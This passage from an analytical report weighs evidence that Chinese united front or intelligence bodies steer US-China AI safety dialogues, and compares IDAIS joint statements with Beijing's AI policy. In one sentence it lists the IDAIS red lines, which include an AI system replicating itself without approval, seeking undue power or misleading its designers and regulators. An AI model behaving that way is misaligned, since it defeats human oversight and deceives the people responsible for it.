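| Foreign Ministry | State Council | Governments and international organisations |
| Ministry of State Security | State Council | Intelligence sources, and scholars whom it meets through front organisations |

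Many Western writers treat all of these bodies as a single system. The Commission counts as united front work any effort by Party organs, government agencies and their affiliates to co-opt or coerce groups outside the Party, including foreigners. By that definition, a Chinese diplomat who wins over a Western scientist at dinner is doing united front work, even though the diplomat works for the Foreign Ministry and the scientist belongs to none of the eleven groups named in Article 5. Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand political scientist, also uses the term for foreign political influence in general. Her 2017 Wilson Center paper, *Magic Weapons*, did much to bring the subject to Western attention, but its case study is New Zealand's politics. In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, she argued that such work had also often made espionage easier.

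US politicians have adopted the broad meaning too. In November 2023, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the leading Republican and the leading Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, released a six-page memo on united front work. According to *House Panel Releases Memo On China's 'Influence' Strategy In The U.S* in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, the memo describes a "unique blend of engagement, influence activities, and intelligence operations" and lists access to advanced foreign technology as one of its aims.

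Joske concludes that united front work and intelligence work are separate but deliberately integrated, so governments can't usually deal with one and ignore the other. In 1939 Zhou Enlai, who ran the Party's foreign affairs, united front and intelligence work, called for "nestling intelligence in the united front". Joske's testimony gives later examples. Officers of the Ministry of State Security have posed as United Front Work Department officials, and the ministry has recruited people whom united front bodies had already cultivated. It also runs organisations that look like united front groups but have undercover officers on their staff. In the late 1990s one senior officer recommended using united front networks to influence the US Congress.

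The Commission's example of this overlap is the 2023 indictment of Liang Litang, a Massachusetts man whom prosecutors accused of passing information about dissidents and community groups to the Department and to China's police ministry. The Commission treated the alleged facts as showing that the two could use the same source. A federal jury in Boston acquitted Liang in February 2025. The Commission reissued the passage a year later without mentioning the verdict, though it had warned that it does not update such excerpts.

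Mattis has argued since 2018 that the Party's influence operations come from its centre, not from overzealous local officials. In his Senate testimony, Mattis (2025) added that the Party concentrates on people and institutions because it keeps control at home by controlling the places where people gather, and that it uses similar methods abroad. An AI safety dialogue is a small gathering place of this kind, attended by prominent scientists. His argument is a reason to expect interest from Beijing, but it is little evidence of which office would act on that interest or whether any has.

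### Returned scholars and associations abroad

United front work reaches science mainly through Chinese people who have studied or worked abroad. Their main organisation in China is the Western Returned Scholars Association, founded in 1913. Article 18 of the regulations describes it as a bridge between the Party and these scholars. The Commission lists it among groups that look nongovernmental but answer to the Department or related bodies. The association openly encourages its members to use their knowledge for China's modernisation.

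In The Strategist's *The party speaks for you* (2020), Joske described how the Party co-opts representatives of a group, including scientists, and then claims the right to speak for everyone in it. A delegation to a dialogue could similarly claim to represent "Chinese scientists" when officials have picked its members, though Joske gave no example involving AI.

Millions of Chinese people have studied abroad and gone home, so belonging to this target group reveals very little. Andrew Yao, who taught at American universities for decades before moving to Tsinghua, is the kind of scientist the association hopes to attract, but that doesn't mean the Department is behind his warnings about AI.

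Joske's best example of an association abroad is the Association of Wenzhou PhDs USA, named after a city in eastern China. By his account, the united front system gave the association a list of potential members, and the association then tried to help the Chinese government recruit US-based scientists. One of its founders later admitted that he had saved Tesla source code to his personal cloud account before joining Xmotors, a Chinese competitor. Joske's testimony contains no evidence that anyone told him to copy the code, and he may have done it with only his next job in mind, so the membership list and the recruiting are better evidence of how the united front system works.

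Joske and Jeffrey Stoff, a China analyst, wrote a book chapter on this subject in 2020. Other associations that promote technology transfer have weaker links to the united front, or no published links. In *Untangling the Web* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied one of them, a British association for Chinese doctoral students who had won Chinese government scholarships. It had 462 members, a third of whom had returned to China, and advertised itself as "a transit point" for technology projects. The China Scholarship Council, which awards the scholarships, is not part of the United Front Work Department.

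### Talent recruitment and the science association

Different Party and state bodies run China's schemes for recruiting foreign-trained scientists. The Party's Organisation Department oversaw the best-known one, the Thousand Talents Plan. The education and science ministries run the Chunhui Cup, a start-up competition for people trained abroad. Imbrie and Fedasiuk estimated that only 39 percent of its participants came from the United States.

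According to their study, the China Association for Science and Technology organised a similar contest in Hangzhou with the local Party organisation. The contest had about a hundred winners a year, with prizes ranging from 200,000 to 5 million yuan. The association is a federation of China's scientific societies, including its main AI society. It has seats in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body through which the Party deals with groups outside its ranks. The Commission treats the conference as part of the united front system.

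The association has a formal place in the united front and has helped to recruit foreign-trained entrepreneurs. A contest in Hangzhou is weak evidence, however, for some people's inference that its exchanges with foreign scientific societies are also united front work. Scientific societies everywhere exchange visitors and hold joint conferences, and an association in a Party-led structure would do so even if nobody had a political purpose for a particular visit.

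Imbrie and Fedasiuk were cautious about the contests too. Fewer than 2,000 people had won prizes in the two they examined, few of the winners had moved to China, and the evidence was too thin to judge how much technology had been transferred. They quoted the head of US counterintelligence as saying that 99.9 percent of Chinese students in the United States were there legitimately. They also described the case of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom US authorities arrested in January 2020. Prosecutors charged him with misleading two government agencies about his connections to the Thousand Talents Plan, and a jury convicted him in 2021.

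All of this concerns how people and knowledge move to China. A recruiter's contacts might help in steering a dialogue, but they are not enough to steer it. A Western participant paid by a talent programme has a conflict of interest that the other participants ought to know about, but the payment alone doesn't show that the participant is delivering a message on China's behalf.

### The Center for China and Globalization

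The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) is the think tank that Western critics most often link to the United Front Work Department. Wang Huiyao and Mabel Lu Miao founded it in Beijing in 2008. It describes itself as nongovernmental, holds meetings with foreign diplomats and scholars, and publishes widely in English. Wang often appears in Western media, where he explains and usually defends Chinese policy.

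Wang's official ties are public. He has been a vice chairman of the Western Returned Scholars Association and a counsellor to the State Council, an advisory post. In May 2018 he was due to speak on a panel about Chinese influence abroad at the Wilson Center in Washington, which had published Brady's paper the year before. Senator Marco Rubio wrote to the centre, objecting that it had not told the audience about Wang's links to the united front. Wang then withdrew.

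Critics infer from Wang's posts that the Department directs what CCG does or says. This is plausible, but the posts have another explanation. United front work inside China gives prominent people outside the Party's core a place in its structures so that they support its policies and bring their contacts with them. Accepting such a place would give Wang, whose main interests are migration and the return of skilled Chinese, access to officials. The Party may therefore have won him over while he still chooses his own topics. *Battling for Overseas Hearts and Minds* (2023), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, allows for a similar possibility among foreigners, since it describes the people who advance the Party's aims abroad as often, though not always, unaware of doing so.

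Evidence of an instruction from the Department to CCG, or of money tied to a particular message, would settle the matter. Without such evidence, foreign hosts can at least introduce Wang with all of his titles and let the audience judge for itself, which is roughly what Rubio asked for.

### The China Reform Forum and "peaceful rise"

Joske's book *Spies and Lies* (2022) gives the most detailed account of a Chinese think tank being used as a covert instrument. The think tank was the China Reform Forum, and Joske attributes the operation to the Ministry of State Security, not the United Front Work Department.

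The forum's chairman was Zheng Bijian, a senior Party theorist who had helped run the Central Party School, where the Party trains its officials. At a conference in southern China in November 2003, Zheng introduced the idea of China's "peaceful rise". He argued that China would become a great power without the wars that had accompanied the rise of Germany and Japan, because its growth depended on the existing world economy. In 2005 he made the argument to American readers in the journal *Foreign Affairs*.

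According to Joske, intelligence officers staffed the forum and managed its foreign contacts. The forum's name and its chairman's career led visitors to believe they were meeting the Party's reformers. Zheng was useful because he was a real adviser with access to China's leaders. The officers around him could decide which foreigners to cultivate, arrange the meetings and report on what the guests said. American scholars and former officials then repeated the message at home as their own judgement, which made it more convincing than a statement from the Chinese embassy.

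Parts of this history were always public. RAND, an American research institute, held joint conferences with the forum, and the Brookings Institution's press published a book of Zheng's speeches in 2005. Zheng's connections are enough to explain why American institutes wanted to talk to him, without supposing espionage. The book has no bearing on Brookings' present dialogue with Tsinghua, which began many years later.

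The claim that the forum's staff were intelligence officers rests on Joske's own research. He identified people and organisations by comparing scattered Chinese-language records, a method he had used in an earlier project. He told The Wire China that he had looked up scientists who published under the name of the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which had no website and whose supposed staff had no institutional email addresses. All of them turned out to work at a Chinese military university that trains specialists in signals intelligence. Some authors he studied in that project had given a military affiliation in Chinese and a different one in English on the same paper.

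Identifying undercover officers is harder, because the ministry does not publish their names. Even so, the pattern has precedents. The Commission names two other organisations as fronts for the ministry, the China International Cultural Exchange Center and CICIR, although it relies partly on Joske's book for this. The exchange center had become the Chinese partner of a fund that the financier George Soros set up in the 1980s to support reform. Soros closed the fund in 1989 and later wrote that China's security police had been running the center.

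Bonnie Glaser and Evan Medeiros, two American specialists on Chinese foreign policy, published a different history of "peaceful rise" in *The China Quarterly* in 2007. In their account, Zheng returned from a visit to the United States in late 2002 worried about American fears of China, and proposed that the Party study the question. The leadership agreed, and China's president and premier both used the phrase in December 2003. Within months they replaced it with "peaceful development". Some Chinese critics thought "rise" would alarm other countries, and others thought "peaceful" would weaken the threat of force against Taiwan.

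Chinese leaders probably would not have argued like this over a slogan meant only to deceive Americans. But both accounts could be true, because Zheng may have believed what he said while the ministry saw its value and organised the audience for it. He would then have been as sincere as the scientist from Chengdu and had hidden backing like the independent consultant, two of the four imagined participants described earlier.

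Joske's claim that the message changed how Western governments treated China is the hardest to prove. The message certainly reached them. In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, then the US deputy secretary of state, opened a major speech on China by praising Zheng, with whom he had spent many hours in conversation. Later in the speech he said that many countries hoped for a peaceful rise but that none would bet their future on it. American policy had other supporters, including companies that wanted access to the Chinese market and officials who wanted Beijing's help with North Korea, so it is hard to tell what would have been different without the forum.

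A host who looked for links to the United Front Work Department in 2003 could have missed the problem because, according to Joske, the forum belonged to another part of the state. Zheng's American guests knew that he was close to the leadership and could discount his optimism accordingly, but if Joske is right, they did not know who had arranged the meeting or who would read the notes.

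## Objections to the united front reading

It is reasonable to ask whether anything like the China Reform Forum, as Joske describes it, is behind an AI safety dialogue. China specialists disagree about how far to take such suspicions, and they debated much of this in 2018, before most of the AI dialogues existed.

In March of that year, two groups of scholars in Australia sent rival letters to a parliamentary committee reviewing new laws on espionage and foreign interference. In November, the Asia Society and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published *Chinese Influence & American Interests*, a report by a group of American specialists. One of them, Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote a dissent in the same volume.

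### How much the label covers

Shirk, in *Dissenting Opinion*, did not dispute the factual research but objected that her colleagues had listed a very broad range of Chinese activities without separating the legitimate ones from those that were "coercive, covert, or corrupt".

Broad definitions of "united front work" cover too much to separate influence efforts from ordinary contact. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, describe it as the responsibility of all Communist Party officials. By that definition, meeting the president of almost any Chinese university counts as united front contact. A broad test also fails to distinguish among Chinese AI safety bodies, since DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that all the institutions in CnAISDA, the Chinese network of such bodies, are subject to state supervision.

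A clue that a dialogue is being steered is useful only if it turns up more often in steered dialogues than in others. Suppose a host thinks there is a one in ten chance that Beijing is steering a meeting, and then learns that the Party committee at the Chinese partner university has an office for united front work. Every Chinese university must have one, so the host should still think the chance is one in ten.

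Even a direct link to the United Front Work Department may mean little, because much of its work is domestic and mundane. ChinaFile's *Holding Sway* (2023) reports that the local branch in Gonghe Village spent nearly a million renminbi in 2022 on snow sports equipment, including sleds and safety nets.

Defenders of the label answer that the Party itself uses the term seriously. Feng and Tatlow cite Jinan University in Guangzhou, which specialises in overseas Chinese affairs. NetAskari, a newsletter that tracks Chinese cyber operations, exposed a database there. A confidential document from the centre that runs the database describes overseas Chinese affairs and united front work as "a contest of political ideologies". Feng and Tatlow conclude that the Party uses this system to find ethnic Chinese semiconductor talent around the world, with Taiwan a major target.

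The Jinan case is much better evidence than a Party committee's organisation chart, because it involves a particular centre, a document and an identifiable group of targets. It doesn't depend on the claim that every official does united front work. But the case is about winning over chip engineers, and a list of engineers wouldn't help anyone get a sentence into a scientists' statement. Supporting the united front reading of an AI dialogue would require a document of similar quality about that dialogue.

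### What officials want and what they achieve

Party regulations require officials to create a favourable international environment, but this isn't evidence that they succeed. Officials who report success to their superiors also have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

Larry Diamond, who co-chaired the Hoover group, defended its conclusions in *Will China Rule the World* (The American Interest, 2018). He said the highest levels of the party-state control a vast, lavishly funded bureaucracy for influencing foreigners. Such an effort, however well organised, could still produce poor results. Shirk thought none of the activities in the report undermined American democratic institutions.

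Americans had a similar argument in 2026 over local opposition to data centres. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a theory that Chinese propaganda was at least partly behind the opposition. The head of American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, wrote that Beijing was trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves". He cited an article about Chinese state media's coverage of rising energy costs near data centres, though residents can see those costs on their own electricity bills. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, thought state media were probably "riding that wave" of existing American division, and other experts called the idea that China was meaningfully driving the opposition far-fetched.

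The scientists' agreement at IDAIS in 2023 can be explained without official steering. A joint statement that warns of losing control over AI may please officials in Beijing, but Stuart Russell had been giving that warning for years before the first meeting, and the Carnegie Endowment study found that some Chinese scientists already shared the worry by the late 2010s.

The defenders' best reply is that some of this activity does harm whether or not it changes policy. The second group of Australian scholars, whose letter Policy Forum (2018) published on 27 March, listed ten kinds of activity, including control of Chinese-language media and intimidation of Chinese Australians for their political views. Someone who stops speaking at public meetings after a threat to relatives has been harmed even if Australia's China policy never changes. The listed activity closest to an AI dialogue is the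 cultivation of prominent Australians to sway elite opinion, and most of the harm from that does depend on whether it works.

A host would still want to know about a failed attempt at steering. But anyone who claims that Beijing has captured a dialogue needs evidence about what the dialogue produced and what would probably have happened otherwise, which a Party regulation can't provide.

### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

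Shirk feared that Americans would react with "an anti-Chinese version of the Red Scare" and put all ethnic Chinese under suspicion. She believed American overreaction could do more harm than Chinese influence-seeking was doing.

The first group of Australian scholars, initially thirty, had made a similar complaint in a letter that Policy Forum (2018) published on 26 March. They objected to a "racialised narrative of a vast official Chinese conspiracy", which they said was already discouraging Chinese Australians from joining public debate. Not all the signatories viewed Beijing favourably. Jocelyn Chey, for example, had warned more than ten years earlier that Confucius Institutes, the language centres that China sponsors at foreign universities, could threaten academic freedom. Chey (2018) writes in *China watchers are not China stooges* that Australian security agencies had suspected her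 and Chinese agents had tailed her.

David Brophy, a historian at the University of Sydney and the contact for the first letter, developed the argument in his 2021 book *China Panic*. In its summary of the book, its publisher complains that some of the loudest alarms came from people on the left who wanted new security laws and closer scrutiny of Chinese Australians. A reviewer in Crikey found Brophy's comparison with the American furore over Russian interference imperfect but instructive, as a warning to journalists who trust intelligence agencies too much and see connections that don't exist. The reviewer also reported that Aaron Patrick of the *Australian Financial Review* had dismissed the book as "tendentious ideological analysis".

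The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme, is the best test of these fears. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced it in November 2018, the same month as Shirk's dissent. Its main purpose was to prosecute the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit, but from the start Sessions also wanted prosecutors to use the law on registering foreign agents against people who secretly promoted China's political agenda.

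The US Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so three MIT Technology Review reporters compiled their own database from court records, interviews and the department's announcements (The China Project, *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*). In December 2021 they reported 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because some defendants, particularly accused hackers, were abroad and never came to trial.

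The cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. They won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, but dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a physicist and engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to go to trial under the China Initiative. The jury could not agree, and the judge later acquitted him and criticised the prosecution's case. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but judges threw out every count. By then he had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars for legal fees from relatives in China and members of his church, according to Freedom House.

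The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign of racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the name had helped create a perception of bias.

The share of defendants with Chinese heritage doesn't prove bias by itself, because the Party's recruiters mostly approach ethnic Chinese. The failed academic cases are more telling, because in several of them prosecutors presented a researcher's omission from a grant form as a sign of something worse. Someone who finds an undeclared tie between a dialogue participant and a Party-linked body could likewise read too much into it.

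The initiative's published cases include no prosecution of a scientist for attending an AI safety dialogue. A critical article is much less serious than an indictment, but it could still keep people away. A Chinese-born researcher at a Canadian university would reasonably hesitate to accept an invitation to Shanghai if the trip might later appear in an account of united front work. The host would lose out too, because such a researcher may be the first to notice that a harmless-looking phrase in the Chinese draft is a government slogan.

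The second group of Australian scholars denied that racism drove the debate. They pointed out that Chinese Australians had helped start it, and that the Party encourages accusations of racism to silence its critics. Donald Emmerson, a Southeast Asia specialist who had attended a meeting of the Hoover group, wrote in a response published by Stanford's APARC that he respected Shirk's view but was less worried than she was about suspicion of ethnic Chinese.

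Defenders also argue that talk of the united front, used properly, reduces the danger by directing attention to organisations. Axios' *The growing international influence of China's Communist Party* (2018) praised the Hoover report but called it a mistake to speak of "Chinese influence" when the problem was the Communist Party's operations. Naming the Jinan centre casts less suspicion on Chinese people in general than a warning about Chinese engineers would. That protection disappears when the organisation named is Tsinghua University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, each of which employs thousands of people. Anyone who works from the Party's own lists will also find ethnic Chinese people named there, most of whom are probably targets who have never agreed to anything.

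The two Australian letters had more in common than their reception suggested. Both groups wanted the authorities to act where there was clear evidence, and both said that Chinese people in Australia deserved the same freedom of expression as everyone else. The name Sally Sargeson appears among the later signatories of both letters. The groups disagreed about whether the published evidence was clear enough to justify general alarm, and the same question arises about the AI dialogues.

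### Western governments do it too

Critics say the united front label securitises diplomacy, meaning that it treats an ordinary activity as a security threat so that exceptional measures against it seem justified. The first group of Australian scholars complained that journalists singled out people with supposed links to the Chinese state and ignored comparable activity by others, including Australia's allies.

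The Biden administration also used unofficial dialogues when it was trying to restore direct military talks with China. Beijing had cut off the talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that her side "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then took the results into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi restored the military channel at their summit in California in 2023.

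Some Western analysts would have called this united front work if a Chinese official had described it. A government used unofficial meetings to put its own proposals to foreigners, and communication between two nuclear powers improved as a result. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told the same outlet that years of quiet Track II discussion had made possible the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Beran and Shanahan both value such dialogues and have worked in or around them, but Beran was also describing something she did in office.

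A cruder version of the argument appears in *A tale of two think tanks*, a 2020 attack on Joske from the Australian Citizens Party, a small party hostile to Australia's security establishment. In it, Richard Bardon claims that united front work abroad differs little from any country's informal diplomacy except in scale. He is unreliable on the institutions, wrongly placing the United Front Work Department under the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. He also dismisses Zhou Enlai's remark about nestling intelligence in the united front as a product of wartime, without addressing Joske's later examples.

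Bardon describes what happened to China Matters, an Australian think tank that arranged discussions of China policy and took members of parliament to China. He cites a News Corp report that five government agencies had given it 1.86 million Australian dollars since 2015, and that three departments would give it no more grants after June 2020. Members of parliament had worried that it was using public money to promote Beijing's agenda. The report also said that politicians on its trips had met leaders of a Chinese think tank with united front links. China Matters' chairman, Kevin McCann, replied that arguing for engagement with China didn't make anyone an agent of influence. An organization that hosts AI dialogues could lose its funding in the same way because of whom its guests had met.

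Defenders of the united front reading accept that all governments try to influence foreigners, but argue that united front work is different because it depends on looking ordinary. In the 2020 report that Bardon attacked, Joske described this work as often covert or deceptive. An American professor asked to carry a White House idea to Beijing can refuse, or can criticise the idea in a newspaper after returning home. A Chinese professor takes a much larger risk by doing either. So hosts can treat the two governments equally without assuming that their guests are equally free.

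Even if united front work looks ordinary, that isn't evidence that any particular ordinary meeting is part of it. If suspicious features in a meeting confirm the united front reading, and their absence also confirms it because the operation is well hidden, then no meeting could count against it. Concealment does give investigators a reason to keep looking, and it means that finding nothing proves less than it would if the work were done in the open.

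### What is known about the AI dialogues

Documenting a link would take evidence that connects a united front body to a particular dialogue. The clearest evidence would be an internal document showing that the body planned the meeting, chose the Chinese delegation or supplied wording for the statement. Payments from the body, or from a foundation it controls, would also count, as would credible testimony from a participant who had received its instructions. A participant's membership of the Western Returned Scholars Association would not be enough on its own, and neither would a speech that matches Chinese policy.

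Five English-language searches of the web and news reports in late 2026 found no account of a united front body organising or directing an AI safety dialogue. This is only modest evidence against such involvement, because the searches did not cover Chinese-language material, where Joske found much of what he knows about these bodies. It is still some evidence, because American politicians and journalists have been looking hard at Chinese involvement in AI policy and would have had good reason to report any connection they found.

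The organisers' accounts of who runs and funds the dialogues count against the united front reading. The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, began as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in California, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI's page on the series. Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of their dialogue since October 2019, according to Tsinghua's CISS in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, fund that dialogue, and neither government does, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. However, Tsinghua is a state university, so the Chinese state pays the salaries of many of the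 Chinese participants.

That dialogue's main publication is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two teams published it in August 2024 and last updated it in January 2026. Because each side keeps its own definition, a government gains less by slipping a word into the glossary than into a joint statement.

Some hosts make outside checks easier. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names the Chinese co-host, the China-U.S. Green Fund, and lists the members of both delegations. The dialogue covers the digital economy, including semiconductors, and is not an AI safety meeting, but a researcher who reads Chinese could look up every name and institution on the list, which is how most documented links come to light.

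The closest thing to united front activity on AI governance is public. In 2026, 16 scientific societies under the China Association for Science and Technology launched a joint initiative on governing AI. They opposed "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", both standard phrases in Chinese diplomacy, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. CoinGeek calls the association nongovernmental, which is misleading because it has a formal place in the united front. A foreign scientist who accepted that description might think that 16 independent societies had separately reached the same view. Still, the societies made their appeal publicly and under their own names, not through a dialogue, and state media reported it.

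Critics of Chinese experts in AI debates rarely name a united front body. When two Chinese experts joined a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026, the critics in Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* pointed to Tsinghua's Party ties and to a committee backed by the science ministry. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong, 2026) describes a campaign by Chinese diplomats and a vice minister of science and technology to shape UN rules for AI, partly because countries that set standards can entrench their lead in a technology. If officials are also steering the unofficial dialogues, the instructions more likely come from the foreign and science ministries than from the United Front Work Department. Both ministries have stated their positions on AI publicly, so readers can compare those positions with the statements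 the scientists signed.

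## Official Chinese positions in scientists' joint statements

If Chinese officials were steering IDAIS, the effect would most likely appear in its joint statements, because the scientists hand these to ministers. Beijing's positions are public, so anyone can compare them with the statements.

### What Beijing proposes

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. According to China Daily, a foreign ministry spokesperson said it drew up blueprints for international discussions and rule-making. Much of the text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) would be uncontroversial at a Western conference, including its provisions on privacy, non-discrimination, risk-based testing, and keeping AI under human control.

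Other passages are recognisably Chinese policy:

- All countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI.
- Countries should not form exclusive groups to obstruct others, or create barriers through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Beijing uses the last phrase for American sanctions and export controls.
- Countries should discuss an international institution for AI within the United Nations.
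- Developing countries should have a greater say, and other countries should help them catch up.

The Initiative also asks developers to make AI technology available under open-source terms.

At least one Chinese official wanted the Initiative raised in meetings with foreigners. In early November 2023 Gao Lin, a bureau director at China's internet regulator, proposed making it a key part of international exchanges and promoting it on various platforms, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Gao was speaking at a conference on technical standards, so his remarks were not an instruction to anyone at IDAIS.

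The follow-up, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came out of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It has 13 points and a milder tone. The plan asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but drops the earlier references to exclusive groups and coercive measures. It makes the UN the main channel for governance, supports the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and proposes joint laboratories and training for developing countries. One point, mainly about safety, covers risk assessment, tiered management, information sharing and emergency response, but includes no red lines and no way for one state to check another's claims. The plan also encourages think tanks to set up platforms for dialogue between researchers and officials from different countries, so it officially approves of meetings like IDAIS.

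At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain or any EU country. The organisation has a decision-making council and a secretariat. Its priorities are to build AI capacity in poorer countries, match AI suppliers with users, and support the UN. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

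The new organisation fits awkwardly with Beijing's position on the UN because it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) noted. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, did not seem to object. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

### The five statements

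The table compares each IDAIS statement with the four positions listed above. The last column lists demands that went beyond Chinese policy when the scientists signed.

| Meeting | Wording close to official policy | Official positions missing | Demands beyond Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Capacity building; sharing AI's benefits; human control | Equal rights; exclusive groups and barriers; the UN; a voice for developing countries | Compulsory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies; independent audits; immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
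| Beijing, March 2024 | Broad access to AI's benefits; inclusive multilateral institutions | Equal rights; exclusive groups and barriers; the UN; a voice for developing countries | Five red lines; registration of large training runs; international audits as a condition of access to global markets |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good; cooperation on safety despite rivalry | Equal rights; exclusive groups and barriers; the UN; a voice for developing countries | Proof of safety before release; verification of other states' claims, eventually with mechanisms on AI chips |
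| Shanghai, July 2025 | Human control; human well-being | None of the four positions appears in the organisers' summary | Verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Shared threat; attention to regions with weak biosecurity | Equal rights; exclusive groups and barriers; the UN | A legal compact on testing and delaying models; safeguards for open-weight models; special responsibility for the United States and China |

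The Oxford statement is a poor test of steering, because the scientists may have written it before Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the date usually given for the meeting. But *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, dates the meeting to "earlier this month".

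The March 2024 meeting in Beijing is a better case. The Initiative was almost five months old, Gao had already proposed promoting it abroad, and three current or former leaders of BAAI, the state-backed institute, signed the resulting statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of this.

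The scientists also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's regulations passed an international audit. This is arguably compatible with the Initiative, because an international audit is not a unilateral measure. Still, the foreign ministry seems unlikely to suggest it, since Chinese companies could lose customers abroad if foreign auditors failed China's regulations. The scientists also asked for measures against the spread of the most dangerous technologies, which American officials could cite to justify export controls.

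IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, goes further still on verification. The scientists wanted states to be able to check safety claims by developers, and perhaps in future by other states, including declarations of large training runs. The possible methods they listed included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. A government that accepted all of this would let foreigners verify what its laboratories were doing. Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 plan contains anything comparable.

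The part of the Venice statement that Beijing could quote most comfortably is its call for states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, distinct from geostrategic competition over capabilities. Chinese diplomats could cite it against Americans who refuse to talk, but Americans could also cite it if China tried to make safety talks depend on chip sales, because a government that accepts the separation can't easily impose that condition.

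The Shanghai signatories probably included people closer to the state. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. One of them, Wei Kai, also chairs a working group in the industry alliance that collected the Chinese companies' safety pledges. The list comes from a copy of the organisers' website hosted elsewhere, so it is less certain than one on their own site would be. If it is accurate, two employees of a state institute endorsed verifiable global red lines that were not in the government's Action Plan, published in the same city the day after the meeting ended.

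Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization nine months before the London meeting, and governments signed its agreement three months after the meeting. A participant acting on official instructions might have tried to have the London statement name the organization as the place to coordinate on AI threats, but the statement doesn't mention it. The only international body the statement names is Interpol, and it assigns a particular responsibility for coordination to the United States and China. That position is closer to what the CICIR essay argued in May 2026 than to Beijing's usual insistence that a few countries shouldn't govern AI for everyone else.

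The London signatories also asked for stronger safeguards on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They wanted governments and developers to delay some releases, particularly of these models, which nobody can recall once they are published. In his July 2026 speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi, in contrast, urged countries to encourage open source. Government departments issued a cooperation plan that same day that also promotes open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

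Some of the demands in the last column had Chinese precedents. Registration was already familiar, since China required companies to file certain public-facing algorithms with the internet regulator. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments". Three months later, the Oxford scientists asked for rapid shutdown procedures. But Zhang stated a general aim, while the scientists wanted developers to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line.

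In 2026, 16 societies under the China Association for Science and Technology published a joint initiative that used the foreign ministry's phrases "technological hegemony" and "small circles". Neither phrase appears in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements. Officials may never have tried to insert such language, or they may have tried and failed because the other scientists objected.

### "Global public good"

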